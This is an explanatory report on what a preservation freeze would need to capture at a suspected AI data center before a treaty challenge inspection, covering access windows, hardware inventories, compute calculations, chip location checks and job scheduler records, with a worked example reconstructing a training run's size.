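# What a preservation freeze would have to capture at an AI data center

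## What a preservation freeze is and when it would apply

A preservation freeze is a duty to stop deleting or altering specified records and equipment at a site, starting when someone requests an inspection there. Here the sites are AI data centers, which house the specialized processors that companies and governments use to train and run AI models. Researchers have drafted several international agreements, none of them in force, that would forbid the largest training runs and let inspectors visit a suspected site at short notice. The operator would still have some hours or days before inspectors arrived, and a freeze would protect the evidence in the meantime. Similarly, American courts require companies that expect a lawsuit to suspend routine deletion of anything relevant to it, a duty called a litigation hold.

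In a hypothetical case, one government suspects a data center in another country of carrying out a prohibited training run. The request for an inspection arrives at noon on Monday, and the inspectors may enter at noon on Tuesday. At midnight the logging system deletes its oldest day of records, because an administrator set it to keep only a fixed number of days. If a training job is running, it saves a new copy of the model every few hours and deletes an older one to make room. By noon on Tuesday, some of the evidence the inspectors came for has been lost through routine operation, without anyone breaking a rule. An operator with something to hide could destroy much more in that time.

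### What the inspectors would find there

Racks of servers take up most of the floor of an AI data center. Each server carries several AI chips, which are processors such as GPUs or TPUs built for the arithmetic of AI models. Fast network links join the chips so that thousands can work on one job, storage systems hold data and saved models, and a separate connection, the uplink, links the building to outside networks. A program called the scheduler assigns jobs to machines. Other equipment supplies power and removes heat. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) names cooling equipment as the key feature that separates data centers from other buildings, and equates a site drawing 10 megawatts with roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100-class chips. Nearly all of these parts automatically produce some record of their operation.

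The same chips can do two kinds of work, training and inference. A training run sets or changes a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Inference runs a finished model to produce outputs, such as an answer to a user's question. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the unit used to measure a run's size) but let existing models continue to serve users.

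Training and inference leave different traces. Scher and colleagues point out that, with 2025 methods, training needs much more bandwidth between chips, because the chips have to keep combining their updates to one shared set of parameters. The two overlap in reinforcement learning, though. It counts as training, but a reinforcement-learning run spends much of its time on inference, generating outputs from the model in order to score them.

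This makes an inspector's job harder than it is in chemical arms control. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari point out in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that sarin has no civilian use, whereas a cluster of GPUs can train medical models or cyberweapons. Inspectors who find the chips still need to know what the chips did, often on days when no inspector was there.

### Inspection on a day's notice

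A challenge inspection is a short-notice inspection of a suspected site, requested by another party or by the inspecting agency. The usual model is the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, which lets any member state demand an inspection of any facility in another member state, which has no right to refuse. Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that no state has yet used this right. The procedure in the Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, includes securing the site and monitoring its exits before the inspectors enter.

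MIRI's draft borrows this arrangement. Under its Article X, a country must grant access to a suspected site on its territory within 24 hours of the call for an inspection. During those hours, other parties may keep the site under surveillance, and their officials may inspect any people or vehicles leaving it. Both the inspected party and the requesting party must approve the team's members, and each country faces at most 20 such inspections a year. The article does not require anyone to preserve records. MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 describes the same November 2025 text and mentions neither a revision nor such a requirement.

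Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched every truck that left the gate, an arrangement that Andersson Sundén and colleagues say lasted thirteen years. Exit checks suit missiles because a missile has to leave by the gate and can't be made to vanish inside the building. Training records can be sent out over the network or deleted on site, and officials at the gate would see neither, though they might catch a technician carrying out a bag of disks. Scher and Thiergart partly recognize the problem in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), where they rate joint monitoring of a data center's gates as feasible within two years and add that joint monitoring of its network traffic may also be desirable, to keep models from leaving that way.

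### Four duties that are easy to confuse

A treaty could order several different things when the request goes out, and a drafter could easily write one while meaning another.

The core of a freeze is suspending deletion. The operator turns off the timers and clean-up scripts that would delete the specified records, while the machines keep running. The closest provision in MIRI's Article X is a promise not to use "deliberate concealment measures" against national technical means (states' own satellites and other remote sensing). That promise hardly covers a deletion timer that an administrator set a year earlier for ordinary reasons.

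The other half of a freeze is leaving chips, servers, disks and meters in place and unmodified. MIRI's draft already imposes part of this permanently. Owners of chips on its register need approval before moving them and may not destroy them without oversight. The rules don't cover disks, which hold most of the records.

Halting jobs is a separate and stronger measure, because it stops the work itself. Under Article IV of the draft, a party that discovers a training run above the thresholds must report and halt it, and the run may resume only with the approval of the treaty's technical body. But this duty applies only after discovery, and a challenge inspection begins from suspicion, so Article IV may not yet oblige anyone to halt anything during the access window (the time between the request and the inspectors' entry).

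New measurements cover only what happens after collection begins. For declared facilities, MIRI's Article VII lists cameras, on-site inspectors, and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a more specialized device that would fingerprint everything passing through a data center's uplink. Someone has to install such devices in advance. At a declared facility, they might already be running when a request arrives. But challenge inspections are partly meant to find undeclared sites, where the only instruments are the operator's own, so a freeze would matter most there.

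If "altering" in the definition covered every change to every file, a freeze would amount to a halt, because a training job alters files continually. A workable freeze therefore has to list the records it covers and let the operator add to them, but forbid anyone to overwrite or remove existing content.

### A run in progress, and a run that ended ten days ago

Suppose first that 10,000 chips are in the middle of a prohibited run when the request arrives. Suspending deletion would keep the saved copies of the model and the job's records, including any the job has yet to produce, but it would also let the run continue. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100 chips would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. At the same rate, 10,000 of them would take about 28 hours, so a run could start and nearly reach the prohibited size within a one-day access window. Only a halt would prevent that, however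 much it disrupted other work on the site.

A careless halt could destroy evidence, however, because cutting the power erases the chips' working memory, which holds the latest state of the model. An order to halt would have to require the operator to save a copy of that state first.

The operator might also stop the run without being asked. For example, staff could end the training job by Monday evening and use the chips to run a chatbot, so that inspectors arriving on Tuesday find only ordinary inference. Whatever the chips are doing by then, a freeze would require the operator to keep the job's records and last saved copy, which the next automatic clean-up would otherwise delete.

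Now suppose the run ended ten days before the request. A halt would interrupt the site's current work without providing any information about the run, and new measurements would cover the wrong period. Leaving the equipment in place would preserve useful proof that the site could have done the work, but the case depends on records that have survived ten days of routine deletion. A freeze cannot recover the records already deleted. If a log keeps 14 days of entries, it still holds the last four days of the run when the request arrives. Without a freeze, only three of those days remain after a one-day wait, and none remain after four.

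So the starting moment matters a good deal, and the 24 hours in MIRI's draft are misleading because they start only when the treaty's Executive Council calls for the inspection, after a party has requested it. The council first considers the information, may ask the suspected party for more, and then has to approve the inspection by consensus. Its initial members are the United States and China, so either country would have to consent to an inspection of its own territory. A party that begins with the draft's dispute procedure gives still more warning, because the other side has 36 hours to acknowledge the concern and five days to explain itself. Those five days alone would be long enough to empty the log in the example.

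If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a parallel version of the text, replaces consensus with a majority vote of a 15-member council. No single member could then veto entry, but the vote would still warn the state to be inspected. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that anomalies in monitored computing should trigger challenge inspections automatically, because states have tended not to accuse a violator with a powerful patron. A freeze seems well suited to an early trigger of this kind. It lets the machines run and admits no foreigners to the building, so a treaty could start it on the first formal notice of a concern, well before any vote on entry.

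### Five questions the evidence must answer

To show that a site carried out a prohibited run, the inspectors need answers to five questions:

1. Was the hardware there?
2. Was it working?
3. Was the work training?
4. How large was the run?
5. Which model came out?

Each answer leaves an innocent explanation possible until the next question is answered. A hall full of chips may have stood idle, a busy hall may have been serving a chatbot, and real training may have stayed below the limit and so been lawful, or at most subject to reporting and approval. The fifth question matters because a finished model can be moved out of the building without the chips. If someone has already trained a dangerous model, Scher and colleagues argue, governments have to control inference as well as training, and to do that they would need to know which model to look for.

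No single record is enough to answer all five questions. A power reading helps show whether the chips were working but gives almost no information about which model they produced. A saved copy of a model is good evidence that training took place somewhere, but not by itself that it took place in this building. A freeze that covered only one kind of record would therefore leave most of those questions unanswered. That would also harm a wrongly accused operator, who needs the same records to show that the chips were doing permitted work.

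A freeze would also make it a breach to delete records after the request, whatever they contained. Without a freeze, a gap in the logs is weak evidence of a violation, since routine deletion could explain it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that if a party refuses to cooperate, others could presume a violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation, and that a treaty could define the refusal itself as a procedural violation. The same approach would suit a broken freeze, but it would only work if inspectors could tell that the missing record had existed.

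### What other proposals say about records

Preservation is uncommon in the literature, unlike challenge inspections. Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements. Their tables list no duty to preserve records, though six of the eight proposals include challenge inspections and five include some reporting of computing use.

Several authors expect records to be available. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, propose that inspectors examine activity logs from the chips, along with records and transcripts of large training runs. They list hidden hardware and doctored logs among the ways to defeat such an inspection, but omit expired logs, which are the more ordinary danger.

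Scher comes closest to a preservation duty with a measure called "recordkeeping and disclosure on request". High-risk organizations would keep an auditable record of code changes, computing workloads and other important activities, and hand over selected parts when inspectors ask. This improves on a freeze in one respect, because it applies all the time and does not depend on a request arriving before records are automatically deleted. But it binds only organizations that have declared themselves, and Scher rates it as weaker evidence than auditors stationed inside the organization, though easier to accept. For covert projects, he proposes international search warrants covering property, files and computers. He reasons that researchers benefit from writing things down and so tend to leave a paper trail. Such a warrant faces the same problem as a challenge inspection if word of it gets out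 early.

Sources disagree about how soon such inspections could begin. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes physical inspection of data centers as deployable now. However, it says the most demanding grade of AI audit, which combines short-notice visits with hardware testing and continuous monitoring for deception, is not yet feasible. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) treats data center inspections as a long-term goal, noting that the International Atomic Energy Agency did not get its model inspection agreement until thirteen years after its founding. It would limit visits to the largest clusters, perhaps to randomly chosen racks, to protect trade secrets. Scher and colleagues write that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

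Hardware that records its own activity would make a freeze less necessary. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes hardware that takes snapshots of a machine's memory at random moments and securely stores a short fingerprint of each one. The developer would later have to produce snapshots that match the fingerprints. The logs could stay on the site until an incident gave someone a reason to check them. Baker and colleagues also describe chips that log traces of their own activity, but they warn that it will probably be possible to circumvent such on-chip methods until research progresses substantially, and that owners may have to replace insecure chips.

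## Hardware inventories and how much computing a site could have done

A hardware inventory is the operator's list of the equipment in the building. It is mainly useful for checking whether the hardware was there. It can also be used to estimate the largest training run the site could have done, since a given number of chips can do only so much arithmetic in a given time. Inventories change slowly compared with logs, but an operator could still falsify some entries within a day, and some of the equipment is small enough to carry out in a bag.

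### What an inventory holds

Large operators usually keep their hardware inventory in an asset database, which staff update when they install, move or repair something. For each AI chip, the database typically lists the model, the serial number, the server it sits in and that server's position in a rack. It may also list the version of the chip's firmware, the low-level software stored on its circuit board. Cabling records show which machines connect to which network switches, which matters because large training runs depend on fast links between chips. Storage drives have their own serial numbers and positions. Other records cover delivery dates, repairs, returns to the manufacturer, and the paperwork for equipment that the operator sold or destroyed.

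An inspector can check part of the inventory by walking through the site. Servers, cables and drives are in plain view, and a label on each server usually gives its model and serial number. Chips are harder to check because they sit inside the server under heat sinks or cooling plates, so reading their labels requires shutting the server down and taking it apart. Running a command that reads the chip's serial number and firmware version is quicker, but the command runs on the operator's machine, where altered software could return any number the operator chose.

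Inspectors could check the inventory against a random sample of chips instead of opening every server. If 5% of the entries in a long list are false, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, whether the site has 10,000 chips or 100,000. If 1% are false, the same chance requires a sample of about 300. Sampling would therefore expose an inventory that was wrong on a large scale, as long as the inspectors picked the chips themselves. It would probably miss a dozen false entries among 10,000, but a dozen chips would hardly change how large a run the site could have done.

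At the site, the hardware's history exists only in the inventory database. Nobody walking the floor can see when a chip arrived, what used to fill an empty slot, or which firmware a chip ran last month. A freeze should protect these entries first, because changing one takes seconds and may leave no evidence of the change in the building. Some entries can be checked against outside records, such as the manufacturer's record of returns or the seller's invoice. Old firmware versions usually have no outside record, so a freeze on equipment should also rule out firmware updates until the inspectors have read the installed versions.

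### From a chip count to the largest possible run

The size of a run follows from four numbers:

FLOP = number of chips × peak rate × utilization × time

A chip's peak rate is the number of operations it could do each second if it never had to wait. Real chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another, and utilization is the share of the peak they achieve. The draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It lists the H100's peak as 990 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At an assumed utilization of 40%, one chip does 396 trillion FLOP per second, and 10,000 chips do about 4 × 10¹⁸ per second. At that rate, they would reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 250,000 seconds, or 70 hours. Scher and colleagues' figures imply 28 hours, but that assumes 100% utilization, which no real run achieves.

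Newer chips shorten these times. NVIDIA's B200, from the Blackwell generation that followed the H100's, peaks at roughly 2,250 trillion FLOP per second in the same format. The newest generation, Vera Rubin, is faster still. The table assumes 40% utilization throughout.

| Chips at the site | 10²³ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100 | 7 hours | 70 hours | 292 days |
| 100,000 H100 | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 29 days |
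| 10,000 B200 | 3 hours | 31 hours | 129 days |
| 100,000 B200 | 19 minutes | 3 hours | 13 days |

With a 24-hour access window, a site with 100,000 H100s could start a prohibited run after the inspection request and finish it 17 hours before the inspectors came in. About 29,000 H100s, or 13,000 B200s, would be enough to finish within the window. But a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about a month even on 100,000 H100s, so most of the evidence would be older than the request.

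The 10²³ column shows the draft's lower limit for post-training, which is further training of an existing model. The draft counts any training of a model that existed before the treaty as post-training. Since a violator could start from one of those models, the lower limit may matter more in practice, and about 3,000 H100s could reach it in a day.

The 40% utilization figure is an estimate. An inspector who wants to clear a site needs an upper limit, which assumes 100% utilization and the fastest number format the chip supports. The draft counts operations either in the format used or as their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, and an H100 does 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 16-bit. On those assumptions, 10,000 H100s could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in 14 hours.

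For a small site, this strict limit can be enough to rule out a large training run. Suppose an operator has 50 H100s and delivery records show they arrived 90 days ago. Even at full speed in 8-bit arithmetic, the chips could have done only about 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP, so they can't have completed a 10²⁴ FLOP run on their own. The operator could still have broken the post-training limit. The result also depends on the delivery date, which the inspectors should confirm with the seller.

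For large sites, the limit excludes very little. Ten thousand H100s installed for 30 days could have done about 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilization, ten times the limit. The figure would be the same if the chips had sat idle all month, because an inventory doesn't record what they computed or for how long.

An operator could close this gap by documenting what the chips did. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this "compute accounting". The operator keeps a register of the chips' activities, lets others verify it, and shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation. At 40% utilization, 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 700,000 H100 chip-hours. The site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days, so its operator would have to account for more than 90% of them. With 100,000 chips the figure rises to 99%, because a prohibited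 run of the same size would take up a smaller share of the site's chip-hours.

A training run could also use more computing than any one building can supply. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with, say, 5,000 chips each could train a model together over long-distance links. Inspectors would then have to add up the inventories of all the sites involved, and if the freeze covered only one site, operators could still edit the inventories at the others.

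### Comparing the inventory with a register

An inventory written by the suspected party is more useful if inspectors already have an earlier version to compare it with. The draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It would require each country to submit a register of its covered clusters, which are groups of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. Each country would have 120 days from the treaty's start to bring all these clusters into declared facilities and submit the register. It would list the chips' location, type and number, their serial numbers or other identifiers where available, and how the chips are linked.

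Countries would have to update the register at least every 90 days. They would also have to give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips, even within the country, and let the treaty's agency observe the move. Broken chips would count as working ones until the agency certified that they had been destroyed, so an operator could not explain a missing chip by saying it had failed.

Suppose the register was last updated 60 days before the request arrives. The inspectors would adjust it for the transfers that the country has announced since then, which would give them a list of the serial numbers that should be in the building. They would compare that list with the operator's inventory from the moment of the request, then check a random sample from each list against the chips themselves. They need the inventory from that moment because the operator could otherwise edit it overnight to match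 the register.

A serial number on the register with no matching chip on the floor suggests an unreported removal, or a failed chip that a technician swapped out and left on a shelf. An unregistered chip on the floor may have been brought in without notice. Honest operators would have mismatches too. If technicians replace 1% of 10,000 chips every quarter from spares that the register does not list, about 67 replacements will accumulate in 60 days. Repair and return records would let the operator explain each one, so a freeze should cover those records too.

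An undeclared site has no register entry to compare, but a violation there is easier to prove. Once the 120 days are over, the draft forbids covered clusters outside declared facilities, so an inspector could prove a violation by counting seventeen H100s in an unlisted warehouse, whatever they had been computing. The serial numbers might also show where the chips came from, because the draft would have the agency track new chips from the factory until someone installs them at a declared site.

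The register doesn't cover storage drives, firmware versions or rack positions. For these, the only list is the operator's own.

### When chips or drives leave during the access window

Removing chips lowers the calculated limit only in proportion to the number removed. The operator of the 10,000-H100 site would have to remove more than 9,000 of them to bring its 30-day figure below 10²⁴ FLOP. H100s usually come in servers of eight that weigh around 130 kilograms each, so the operator would have to move over 1,100 servers, weighing nearly 150 tonnes, past officials who may inspect every vehicle. The removal would also leave empty racks, loose cables and a power supply far too large for the remaining machines.

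Removing chips makes more sense at a small site. The draft's examples of a covered cluster include three eight-chip H100 servers in one building. Removing one server would leave 16 chips, too few to exceed the threshold. An operator might also remove chips to save them from confiscation and use them later, regardless of what inspectors conclude about the site's past computing.

The draft allows owners to move chips without advance notice in an emergency, for safety or security reasons, and report it as soon as practicable. A freeze would need to suspend that exception or require an outside official to accompany the chips, since otherwise an operator could report an emergency and remove the chips overnight. Ordinary repairs are easier to accommodate, because technicians could still replace failed chips if they kept the old ones in the building and recorded when and from where they had removed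 them.

Drives are much easier to remove. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up 200 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and a large data-center drive holds many times that. A technician can pull a drive from the front of many servers while they are running and put it in a pocket. Removing a drive doesn't change the calculated limit, because drives don't do the training arithmetic, but the drive may hold the only copy of the model or of the logs that describe the run.

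If the inventory lists drives individually, an empty bay would show that a drive was missing, and a replacement would have a serial number that didn't match. Server logs may also show when the drive disconnected, but none of these records would show what was on it. If the operator copied the data out over the network, every drive would still be in place, and only network records could show the transfer.

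Routine disposal could also destroy evidence. Many operators have failed drives shredded to protect their customers' data, and a contractor could shred drives that hold evidence without knowing it. Under a freeze, failed drives should go into a locked cage until the inspectors have seen the list.

### How far identity and location checks have come by late 2026

Inspectors would have less to count if they could confirm each chip's identity and location remotely. Export controls have driven most of the work on remote checks. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 such chips there in 2024 and 2025.

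The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require a way to verify whether exported chips have been diverted. In November 2026 negotiators were considering adding it to the annual defense bill. The chip industry's trade association had called the tracking rules "potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him they could implement the safeguards, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article.

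NVIDIA already has a tool for part of this inventory, Fleet Intelligence, which it first presented as optional software for managing large numbers of chips. On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States, so that they can verify the identity and location of their products for US export-control audits. The tool covers more than 100,000 data center chips, about as many as one very large site might hold. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) points out that the announcement included neither a start date nor a list of the chip models affected.

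The operator installs a small program on each server that sends inventory data and measurements to NVIDIA's cloud service. On newer chips, the tool also performs attestation, a cryptographic check of identity and firmware. According to NVIDIA, the chip measures its own configuration and signs the measurements with a certificate stored on the device. An NVIDIA server compares them with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. The checks run daily or on demand.

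Attestation is much stronger evidence than a serial number read through the operator's software, because altering that software isn't enough to forge the attestation's signature. But it works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, so inspectors couldn't use it on the H100, which is the draft treaty's unit of measurement.

The most useful feature for a freeze is that the data goes to NVIDIA's servers, where the operator can't secretly change it. The operator could still switch the program off, but the reports would then stop at a known time, and a freeze could treat that as a breach. The bigger obstacle is probably political. Because an American company holds the data, the Chinese government would have little reason to accept it as evidence against a Chinese site, or as proof that the operator had done nothing wrong at an American one.

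Fleet Intelligence judges location partly from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). In the general method, a server at a known location sends the chip a signal and measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If the reply arrives within one millisecond, the chip can be at most 150 kilometers away, and measurements from several servers narrow down the area.

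An operator can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner than physics allows. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) explains that delaying replies would produce a suspiciously wide range of possible locations.

The method is still too coarse for a challenge inspection. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* gives its median accuracy as about 60 miles, and the Center for AI Safety puts its accuracy at about 50 miles. Both groups support the Chip Security Act. Voltgrid News attributes a figure of about 20 miles at best to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and adds that the method can't reliably distinguish nearby data centers. This accuracy is usually enough to show which country a chip is in. But during an access window, a truck could take chips to a warehouse ten miles away without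 visibly changing the estimate, and unplugged chips send no replies.

The cryptographic key inside the chip is another weak point. Someone who extracted it could answer location checks from a computer in the permitted place while the chip was elsewhere. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose recognizing each chip by its physical characteristics instead of a stored key. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

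CSET researchers compared five kinds of location check, and one of them, Jacob Feldgoise, told Tavenner that only physical inspections and delay-based checks were currently verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable enough to recommend. Inventory management tools were not secure enough. Delay-based checks were also more cost-effective for catching smugglers, with physical inspections as a useful supplement. In a challenge inspection, physical inspection would come first and delay-based checks would supplement it, because the inspectors need to know whether the chips are in one particular building.

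Physical inspections work only if the operator can't prepare for them. The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 lists "periodic on-site audits or inventories" among the acceptable methods. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" visits need not be random or at short notice, so an operator could move incriminating equipment out before the auditors arrived. Scher and Thiergart suggest a low-tech alternative in which inspectors count the chips once and install cameras to confirm that none leaves. This could start immediately at declared sites if governments granted access, but an undeclared site would have no cameras.

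## What job scheduler records show

An inventory shows the most computing a site could have done. Scheduler records narrow that down by listing which jobs held which chips and for how long. They are often the quickest way to find a large run that has already ended. They are weaker evidence of what a job computed, since a scheduler can assign machines without any information about what the program does with them.

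The best-known schedulers for AI work are Slurm, which comes from scientific supercomputing, and Kubernetes, which comes from cloud services. Meta uses Slurm on its research clusters, according to *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik et al., 2024). OpenAI wrote in 2021 that it had scaled Kubernetes clusters to 7,500 machines, and xAI said in 2023 that it had built its training software on Kubernetes, though both companies may have changed their systems since.

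Some sites run both Slurm and Kubernetes, so a freeze should cover every scheduler on the site. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Swiss supercomputer Alps used Slurm to train the open language model Apertus, and that Alps staff are moving a smaller partition to Kubernetes for inference and other services.

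### From submission to exit

To train a model on 256 servers using the job scheduler Slurm, an engineer writes a short file called a job script, which gives the number of servers, a time limit and the commands to run. When she submits it, Slurm gives the job an ID number and puts it in a queue. The job needs all 256 servers to start, so Slurm waits until they are all free and allocates them together.

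If one server fails during training, the whole job usually stops, because the chips depend on one another's updates. Slurm can then put the job back in the queue under the same job number. When the job starts again, the training program loads the last checkpoint and continues from there. This may happen many times before the job finishes, reaches its time limit or is cancelled.

A Kubernetes job follows much the same path. The engineer submits a description of the job, and Kubernetes divides the work into pods, each a small group of programs that runs on one machine. Standard Kubernetes has traditionally placed pods one by one, so sites that train large models often add a queueing tool that holds each job until there is room for all its pods.

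| Stage | What Slurm records | What Kubernetes records |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | User, account, job name, time, command, working directory, resources requested | Job name, project area, software image, command, resources requested, time |
| Queue | When the job could first have run, and why it waited | "Pending" status, and events giving the reason |
| Allocation | Names and number of servers, chips allocated | The machine assigned to each pod |
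| Start | Start time, plus a record for each program launched as a "step" | Start time of each program |
| Failure and restart | The failed server and the number of restarts | Exit code, restart count, replacement pods |
| End | End time, final state, exit code | Completion time, "Complete" or "Failed" status |

The Slurm fields come from SchedMD's *sacct*, the manual for the command that lists past jobs. The account is usually the project that pays for the job. An exit code of zero means that the program ended without reporting an error. The final state is more specific and shows whether someone cancelled the job or whether it ran out of time, lost a server or was stopped for a more urgent job.

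Kubernetes usually keeps more detail about the software, because the job description includes the command and the software image. But it has no built-in accounting database, so deleting a job also deletes its description, unless the site has exported a copy. The description also doesn't reliably identify who submitted the job. Inspectors need the audit log for that, which exists only if the site has turned it on.

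### Accounting records, logs, events and job output

An order to preserve "the scheduler logs" could miss most of what inspectors need, because schedulers and jobs write several kinds of records in different places.

Slurm's accounting database holds the fields in the table. It keeps them indefinitely unless an administrator sets a limit, according to SchedMD's manual for the database program's settings, *slurmdbd.conf*. Daemon logs are separate text files in which Slurm's background programs record errors and other details of their own operation. They contain less information about each job, but an optional setting makes the database program log the address and user behind every request it receives. This could help inspectors find out who changed a job record after the request for an inspection.

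Cluster events describe the machines, for example when a server went down. Slurm stores these events in its database, while Kubernetes by default deletes its events after an hour. Inspectors can match events against job records. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) attributes a job's failure to a chip error if the error occurred within the twenty seconds before the job failed. Such a match is modest evidence that the job record is genuine, since a forger would have to make records from two separate systems match.

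A training program prints output as it runs, such as the current training step, the error rate and the number of tokens (pieces of text) processed per second. This output is usually the best evidence of whether a job was training, but Slurm's database stores only the path to the output file. The file is in ordinary storage, where the user can delete it.

Job scripts are nearly as useful, because they contain the commands that started the program. Slurm stores them in its database only if an administrator has turned that feature on. In *Plans to introduce purging parameters for the database job_script_table?* (2025), Ole Nielsen, who helps run a cluster at the Technical University of Denmark, explained why a site might leave it off. His site keeps job records back to its first day, but stored scripts would have made the database grow without limit. SchedMD has since added a way to delete scripts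 separately. A freeze at a site like this could preserve years of job records but no scripts.

Without a job's script or output, it is hard to tell whether the job was training or inference. *OmniPilot* (2026) drew on a Slurm database of 500,000 jobs that recorded how busy the chips were and how each job ended, but not which model each job ran. Only 903 jobs could be identified as resembling runs of vLLM, a popular inference program.

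### Finding a large run among small jobs

Most jobs on a busy cluster are far too small to matter for a treaty. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) examines Slurm records from an 800-chip H100 cluster in Japan that only one medical-AI project used. Jobs on 17 or more servers made up 3.3% of all jobs but took 73.3% of the chip-hours. Kokolis and colleagues found that over 90% of jobs on Meta's research clusters used less than one server, and that these jobs accounted for under 10% of chip-hours. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) reports a similar imbalance among 7,399 jobs on another cluster. Inspectors can therefore start with the jobs that used the most chip-hours.

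Job sizes can also be a clue to a project's stage. Konishi and colleagues saw a steady flow of jobs on 17 to 32 servers from mid-January to early March 2025, while the project was training existing models on new text. From mid-February, jobs on 3 to 16 servers became more common, probably because the team had moved on to fine-tuning. Inference services often run as many separate copies on a few chips each, so a single job across 2,000 chips is more likely to be training, though a large batch of inference could look the same.

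Interruptions are another clue. In Meta's records, jobs on 1,024 chips ran for an average of 7.9 hours between hardware failures, and Kokolis and colleagues estimate 1.8 hours for jobs on 16,384 chips. One 1,024-chip job returned to the queue 35 times. A record of thousands of chips running for weeks without a restart would therefore look odd.

Restart records are becoming a less reliable clue because newer training software can keep a job running when a machine fails. *PHOENIX* (2026) cites a rate of one failure every 18 minutes at around 100,000 chips and describes a method that swaps in a replacement, losing at most the interrupted training step. A run that used this method might leave very few restart records.

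### Reconstructing one run from twelve records

This example uses twelve invented records from a site whose B200 servers have eight chips each. All twelve records have the same user, account and working directory.

| Job | Chips | Start | Hours | How it ended | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7201 | 16 | Day 1, 08:00 | 1.0 | Completed | 16 |
| 7204 | 2,048 | Day 1, 10:00 | 0.5 | Failed | 1,024 |
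| 7205 | 2,048 | Day 1, 11:00 | 21.0 | Server failure | 43,008 |
| 7205 | 2,048 | Day 2, 08:30 | 30.5 | Server failure | 62,464 |
| 7205 | 2,048 | Day 3, 15:30 | 0.5 | Server failure | 1,024 |
| 7205 | 2,048 | Day 3, 17:00 | 16.0 | Cancelled | 32,768 |
| 7219 | 32 | Day 4, 09:30 | 2.0 | Completed | 64 |
| 7220 | 1,920 | Day 4, 10:00 | 25.0 | Server failure | 48,000 |
| 7220 | 1,920 | Day 5, 11:30 | 18.5 | Server failure | 35,520 |
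| 7220 | 1,920 | Day 6, 06:30 | 23.5 | Cancelled | 45,120 |
| 7231 | 2,048 | Day 7, 07:00 | 26.0 | Completed | 53,248 |
| 7236 | 32 | Day 8, 10:00 | 3.0 | Completed | 96 |

The three small jobs used only 176 chip-hours in total. Judging by their timing, they were probably a test before the run and two evaluations of the model. The other nine records look like one run. On day 4, someone seems to have cancelled the job, evaluated the model and resumed the run on 240 servers instead of 256. The records can't prove that job 7220 continued the model from job 7205, but the job's output or checkpoints might.

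The nine large records total 322,176 chip-hours. With the B200's peak of 2,250 trillion FLOP per second and the 40% utilization assumed earlier, that gives:

322,176 × 3,600 seconds × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is just above the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴, but the run would have stayed under the limit if utilization had been below about 38%. Real runs fall on both sides of that figure. *Apertus* (2025) reports about 6 million GPU-hours and 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP for its largest model, which implies roughly 32% of the chips' 16-bit peak. Konishi and colleagues measured 36% to 41% of the 8-bit peak in test runs on a single cluster, depending on how many servers they used. If the job's output lists the tokens processed, inspectors can calculate the run's size from the token count and the model's parameter count, without assuming a utilization.

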